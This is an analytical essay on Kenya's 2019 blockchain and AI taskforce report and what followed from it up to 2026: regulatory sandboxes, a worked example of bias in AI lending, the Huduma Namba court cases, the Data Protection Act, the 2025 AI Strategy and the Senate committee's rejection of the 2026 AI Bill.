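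Kenya's Capital Markets Authority had already issued guidance for its own fintech sandbox in March 2019. The Pathways Commission (2019), an Oxford-based body, cites this guidance in a case study. BitcoinKE lists the sandbox among the projects and organisations that the taskforce report highlights.

Ndemo had given a different reason for sandboxes in 2018. In ITWeb Africa's *Lack of legislation won't curb Kenya's blockchain enthusiasm*, he said Kenya had no full legal framework for blockchain in transport, education or finance, so the plan was to test innovations in a sandbox until it had one. His concern was missing laws, whereas the sandboxes Nyabola describes would exempt innovators from existing laws. Such exemptions need more care, because the suspended laws may be protecting somebody.

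A hypothetical example shows how a sandbox could work for AI. A company wants to lend to shopkeepers based on an AI credit score, but a rule requires a loan officer to approve every loan.

1. **Entry.** The company applies, explains how its model works and shows that it can cover losses. The regulator admits it for 90 days, with at most 1,000 applicants and loans of up to 5,000 shillings.
2. **Relaxed rules.** The regulator waives the loan-officer rule for the trial. The rules on fraud, stating interest rates and collecting debts still apply.
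3. **Supervision.** The company reports approvals, repayments and complaints every two weeks, and the regulator can stop the trial at any time.
4. **Exit.** The regulator lets the company operate fully, orders changes and a second trial, or closes the service. It may also decide that the loan-officer rule is out of date and propose a new one.

The 90 days match a proposal for an AI sandbox that came out of a meeting in Nairobi, as Kamau (2026) reported in *Kenya urged to pilot AI regulatory Sandbox*.

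Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and this happens:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 500 | 500 |
| Got a loan | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) |
| Failed to repay | 30 (10% of borrowers) | 8 (4% of borrowers) |

The women who got loans were safer borrowers than the men, which suggests that the model applied a stricter standard to women and rejected some who would have repaid. According to Akello, this can happen because lending apps judge borrowers by their browsing history and other traces of online behaviour, and women with less access to phones and the internet leave fewer traces.

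The regulator could check whether the score underrates women by asking the company to make small loans to a random sample of the people it had refused. If the refused women repaid as often as the men who got loans, the score was underrating them. Few lenders would run this test on their own, but the cap on loans makes it inexpensive.

How well a sandbox works depends on the regulator's powers and interests. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, the OECD advises regulators to ask whether they have the legal power to grant an exemption and whether something less intrusive would do. A central bank may be able to waive its own licensing rules but not the constitutional right to privacy. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists the central bank, the Capital Markets Authority and the data protection commissioner among the bodies that now oversee Kenya's financial sector. The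 commissioner's office did not exist in July 2019, so anyone opening a sandbox then would have had no specialist privacy regulator to consult.

### Risks without a remedy

The table compares the risks with the measures that Nyabola, Akello and the newspapers describe. The report itself may contain more detail.

| Risk | Nearest measure | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Public education, investment in skills | General; no plan for civil servants |
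| Loss of privacy | Consent management, policies to protect rights | Specific for patients, general for everyone else |
| Bias and bad data | Local research, analysis of risks | General; no required testing |
| Unsuitable foreign systems | Local research, digitised records | Partial; more local data, but no check on imported systems |
| Cyberattacks | Cybercrimes Act and its committee | Specific |
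| Drones and other physical weapons | None beyond the general risk analysis | Poor |

The recommended measures best matched the risk of cyberattacks, where parliament had already passed a law and the taskforce only had to recommend enforcing it. Some other measures could have made a risk worse. Shared digital records would remove clerical jobs, and Huduma Namba would give the state far more personal data.

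### Privacy and profit

Nyabola's main objection was that the plans for AI depended on collecting vast amounts of data about citizens and then making money from it. The report named profitability as a desirable result of using AI and proposed that the government be the main collector of data. The taskforce wrote the report before Kenya had its Data Protection Act, and Nyabola found it telling that the plans for deploying AI took no account of major concerns about privacy and autonomy.

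Nyabola's own list of risks shows that the taskforce knew about the danger to privacy, so her criticism works best as a point about priorities. The taskforce still recommended a national identity database and, by her account, didn't change the plan because of that danger. The word "profitability" is harder to judge because Nyabola doesn't say what kind of gain the taskforce had in mind. A ministry could save public money by catching false invoices, which harms nobody's privacy, or it could sell health records to insurers, which does great harm.

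According to South Africa Today's summary, the taskforce said that effective regulation would balance the protection of citizens with innovation by private companies. There is a good case for this balance, because heavy rules favour banks and foreign technology companies, which can afford lawyers, over a Kenyan start-up with ten employees. If local developers give up, Kenya is left with the imported systems that the taskforce warned about.

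Giving start-ups room to experiment is a weak reason to let the state collect the whole population's fingerprints before data protection rules are in place. People can usually refuse a start-up's service, but the government threatened to deny services to people who didn't register for Huduma Namba. Kenyans had a right to privacy under the 2010 constitution, but no detailed rules on personal data and no regulator to complain to.

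Ndemo warned in 2018 that if Kenya adopted blockchain "without the legal framework there will be problems", and the same was true of personal data. A data protection bill already existed when the taskforce handed over its report. Passing it before the state collected any more data would have protected citizens without holding back start-ups.

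## What became of the recommendations, 2019–2026

Parliament passed the data protection bill less than four months after the handover, and President Kenyatta signed it in November 2019. Much of the pressure for the law came from people who had gone to court over Huduma Namba, the identity number that the taskforce had just endorsed, so the taskforce can take little credit for it.

### Huduma Namba in court

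Nyabola writes that members of minority groups sued over Huduma Namba because it did nothing about the bias in the old system, and because they considered it unconstitutional to coerce people into registering. She says the suit forced the government to suspend Huduma Namba and hastily pass a law putting the constitutional right to privacy into effect.

The High Court gave its two main judgments on Huduma Namba after the Data Protection Act had passed. In January 2020, in *Nubian Rights Forum v Attorney General*, three judges allowed the government to continue only if it first put a comprehensive regulatory framework in place. They also struck down the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates. In October 2021 the court halted the rollout of the Huduma card because the government had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, an advance study of how a system could harm the people whose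 data it uses. President William Ruto, who succeeded Kenyatta in 2022, later replaced Huduma Namba with a new number called Maisha Namba.

The 2021 judgment matters for AI because the Act requires such an assessment for any risky use of personal data. Before training a model on patients' files to predict who will miss appointments, a hospital would have to consider, for example, whether staff might give fewer appointments to patients the model flagged. The taskforce's recommendation to analyse the risks of AI had been general.

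The Act also regulates automated decisions. If a lender's software rejects a trader's loan application without human involvement, the trader can ask the lender to reconsider. But the Act covers only personal data, which several of the uses the taskforce proposed do not require. For example, it gives herders no remedy if they go to the wrong pasture because of a drought model trained on weather records.

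### The first two years

In May 2021 Nyabola found that the government had begun to carry out only one of the report's recommendations, the identity database. But the government had announced the registration drive for Huduma Namba before it received the report, and Nyabola described the scheme as the result of decades of attempts to reform the identity system. By her account, the report had therefore started nothing new in almost two years. The brain trust and the AI sandboxes were still proposals.

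Her count may be slightly too low, because it omits the cybercrime committee that the taskforce wanted in place and whose work CIPIT later described. But parliament had provided for the committee in the 2018 Act, so here too the taskforce was supporting something the government had already decided to do.

Nyabola considered the implementation plan vague and feared another expensive project that the state could neither run nor afford. In her view, major announcements in Kenyan technology policy were often followed by little visible action. She asked for a review of the AI systems already in use, a framework for applying the Data Protection Act to AI, and training so that politicians and researchers could judge proposals for themselves.

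The report's political timing was also poor. The taskforce had built its case around President Kenyatta's Big Four Agenda, and he left office three years after it delivered the report. His successor had little reason to measure his ministries against the report.

### The sandboxes that opened

The Capital Markets Authority issued its sandbox guidance four months before the handover, so the report did not cause that sandbox either. The Communications Authority also has a sandbox, which the OECD's catalogue page for *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya* describes as a way for ICT innovators to work more closely with the regulator, whose remit includes telecommunications, broadcasting, cybersecurity and electronic commerce.

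Either sandbox could suit some AI products. A company with an automated investment adviser might apply to the Capital Markets Authority, and one with a system for blocking fraudulent text messages might apply to the Communications Authority. Software that reads X-rays would fit neither, because its main risks are medical. Nyabola's account of the report describes sandboxes for AI in general, which a regulator for one sector can't offer.

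### From the Master Plan to the AI Strategy

The next major plan was the National Digital Master Plan 2022–2032. Digital Watch's *The Kenya National Digital Master Plan 2022-2032* lists the adoption of blockchain, AI and the internet of things among the plan's aims, alongside a cybersecurity framework. The plan's main contribution on AI was to call for a national strategy covering access to datasets, research, skills, ethics, safety, investment by national and county governments, and standards and tools for evaluating AI systems.

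The 2019 report already covered most of these subjects. The evaluation tools were a useful addition, because neither Nyabola nor Akello had found any requirement in the report to test systems before using them on the public.

Some later papers wrongly credit the taskforce with a 2022 AI strategy. The 2022 document was the Master Plan, and the ICT ministry did not publish an AI strategy until March 2025.

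The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) cites the taskforce's report as an earlier policy effort. It summarises the taskforce's view of regulation as balancing support for innovation and competition against the protection of "consumers, market integrity, financial stability, and human life". The first three are typical concerns of a financial regulator, which fits the report's emphasis on payments and fintech.

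The citation shows that the ministry remembered the report but is weak evidence that the report shaped the strategy. The ministry had a more recent instruction in the Master Plan, and it gathered its own evidence through interviews, focus groups, an online survey and meetings at innovation hubs in the counties. People from the AI sector elected a working group from among themselves, whereas the minister had appointed the taskforce. Germany, the European Union, Canada and Britain supported the work.

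The two documents compare as follows. The 2019 column relies on the accounts by Nyabola, Akello and Business Daily.

| Subject | Taskforce report, 2019 | AI Strategy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | More prominent than AI | One of several technologies that AI can improve |
| Data | Digital records, a single identity number | National quality standards, rules for sharing data, "data labs" with cleaned datasets |
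| Skills | Public education, training for farmers and medical staff | AI in schools and universities, training for teachers, work visas for foreign specialists |
| Research | Encouragement of local research | Regional centres of excellence, small models for local problems |
| Ethics | Policies to protect rights, analysis of risks | Auditing and redress, frameworks for risk and safety |
| Regulation | Permissive rules, sandboxes, enforcement of cybercrime law | A national AI policy, laws that can adapt to new technology |
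| Infrastructure | More fibre-optic cable | More fibre, three data centres for AI, a chip factory |

The ministry also defined its terms, as Nyabola had wanted. It described AI as a collection of technologies that use machine learning, data processing and "algorithmic systems" to do work that normally takes human intelligence. This definition is an improvement but still very broad. It would cover a program that applies a fixed formula to decide who gets a farm subsidy, because the program is an algorithmic system doing work that a clerk would otherwise have to do.

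The strategy goes further than the report on data. The taskforce's proposals dealt mainly with paper records, while the ministry also planned incentives for companies and research institutions to share their data. The ministry needed to do more because the data shortage that the taskforce had warned about in 2019 persisted. Oxford Insights, a consultancy whose 2023 ratings the ministry reproduced, gave Kenya 44% for data availability. People the ministry interviewed complained of outdated record-keeping and of government offices that still worked by hand.

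Research had also changed little. Akello found no government funding for AI research in 2022, and three years later the ministry listed the same gap and a heavy reliance on foreign organisations and private companies. AI had created some clerical work, such as labelling data, although the taskforce had worried that it would eliminate such work. Interviewees said that more than 40,000 people had received AI training, but that many Kenyans who worked in AI were stuck in labelling and other entry-level jobs.

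The ministry extended the concern about employment from the civil service to manufacturing, farming and services, and proposed retraining. It also named deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, as a danger. Nyabola's list of the dangers in the taskforce's report does not include them.

Some of the strategy's targets are hard to believe. The government had built about 8,900 km of fibre in ten years, but the ministry expected the state and private companies to lay more than 100,000 km by 2027. It also wanted a national factory making AI chips within five years. A factory for advanced chips usually costs over $10 billion, while Citizen Digital puts the cost of the whole strategy at 152 billion shillings or more, roughly $1.2 billion. A plant for older kinds of chip would be cheaper, but those chips are of little use for training large models. The target for public–private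 partnerships, which the taskforce had also favoured, was only two projects in five years.

According to Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, some technology-policy specialists considered Kenya's strategy premature and too close to the European Union's approach, which sorts AI systems by risk.

### Successors to the brain trust

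Several later bodies partly resemble the brain trust. The ministry's strategy proposes two task forces, one on AI threats to cybersecurity and one on data. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy* that the Cabinet set up a Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence in July 2026 to drive the strategy and coordinate policy.

A Cabinet committee has authority that the brain trust would probably have lacked, since ministers can direct their own departments and argue for money. But the taskforce wanted experts to follow developments abroad and warn the ministry early, which ministers rarely have the time or training to do. The two bodies would work best together.

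In December 2026 a government technical committee proposed a national framework against AI-enabled cyber threats, including deepfakes (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*). The taskforce had also named cyberattacks as a risk, and its answer was to enforce the 2018 Act. Enforcement is still sensible for fraud and hacking, but it comes after the damage, and a fake video released the night before an election can mislead voters before the police start investigating.

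### The Artificial Intelligence Bill

The Robotics Society of Kenya drafted an AI bill in 2023, but it won no meaningful support from the government, regulators or companies. In April 2024 the Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice for organisations that develop or use AI.

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, then sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026. Nyarangi (2026), in *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*, wrote that it was meant to fill gaps in existing laws, including the Data Protection Act. The bill had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April. The Senate sent it to its ICT committee and gave the public until 5 May to comment, according to Ngugi (2026), in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*.

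The Bill would create three bodies, which Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, described:

- an AI Commissioner, who would register and audit AI systems, investigate complaints and enforce the law
- an AI Authority, which would set standards and run sandboxes for start-ups
- an advisory committee, which would inform the government about new risks and trends

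The last two come closer to the taskforce's proposals than anything the government had set up by then. The resemblance is weak evidence that the taskforce influenced them, though, because many countries had adopted sandboxes and expert committees since 2019. The advisory committee would also be more official than the brain trust. Its members would include representatives of the ICT ministry, the data protection commissioner and the national science commission, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Bill Proposes AI Regulator, Sh5mn Fine for Offenders*.

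The commissioner is the larger break with the 2019 report, because the taskforce wanted permissive rules and the commissioner could inspect systems, summon people and demand records. The post would also be hard to fill. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026* (2026) lists qualifications including a master's degree, ten years in a relevant field such as AI governance or data protection, and ten years managing public and private institutions. Few Kenyans would have all three, and some of those who do probably work for the companies the commissioner would regulate.

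Offenders would face fines of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or a percentage of annual turnover, and up to two years in prison for offences such as making harmful deepfakes.

### Policy first or law first

The ICT committee rejected the Bill in October 2026. Ngugi reported that the committee found the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. It feared that fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would together drive local developers out of the market. Ngugi thought the concern was fair, since most Kenyan AI companies are start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have little money.

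This is the taskforce's old argument for permissive rules, and it is a good reason to change the Bill but a weaker one to drop it. Senators could lower the fines for small companies, or require registration only for systems that make serious decisions about people, such as whom to hire or treat.

The committee's other reason for its advice to the Senate was that legislation should wait for a national AI policy, as Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. In *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*, CIPIT had already pointed out that the Bill came before the policy it should have been based on, and asked whether Kenya's AI sector was mature enough for binding law.

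The policy has been slow to arrive. The ministry's 2025 strategy made it an early milestone, and the ministry brought experts together that November to begin drafting it. The ministry opened a draft policy on AI and other emerging technologies for public comment in July 2026. Waiting for the final version has advantages, because the policy could settle which uses of AI are risky enough to regulate and which existing regulators should handle them. Parliament might then find that it doesn't need three new bodies.

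But a policy doesn't bind companies, and AI systems already make decisions that affect people. Monyango's opinion piece in The Standard, *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, argued that institutions must remain answerable for outcomes when AI influences hiring, lending and insurance. Petitioners had told the High Court in February 2026 that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. In September, John Kiarie, a member of parliament, called for tougher safeguards in discussions that also covered whether existing laws were enough, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kiarie seeks tougher safeguards as AI takes root in Kenya* (2026).

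A short law could meet the most urgent needs while the ministry finishes its policy. It might require lenders and employers to test their systems for bias and to give reasons when they turn someone down, and the data protection commissioner could enforce it. The time Kenya has already spent planning also weakens the case for waiting. The taskforce recommended in 2019 that the government write policies to promote AI and protect human rights, and seven years later the main one is still a draft.

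The full Senate decides whether the Bill proceeds, so the committee's advice alone does not end it. In late August, Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), an entry in an online tracker of parliamentary business, showed the Bill awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote. In early December, Kenya still had no law dedicated to AI.
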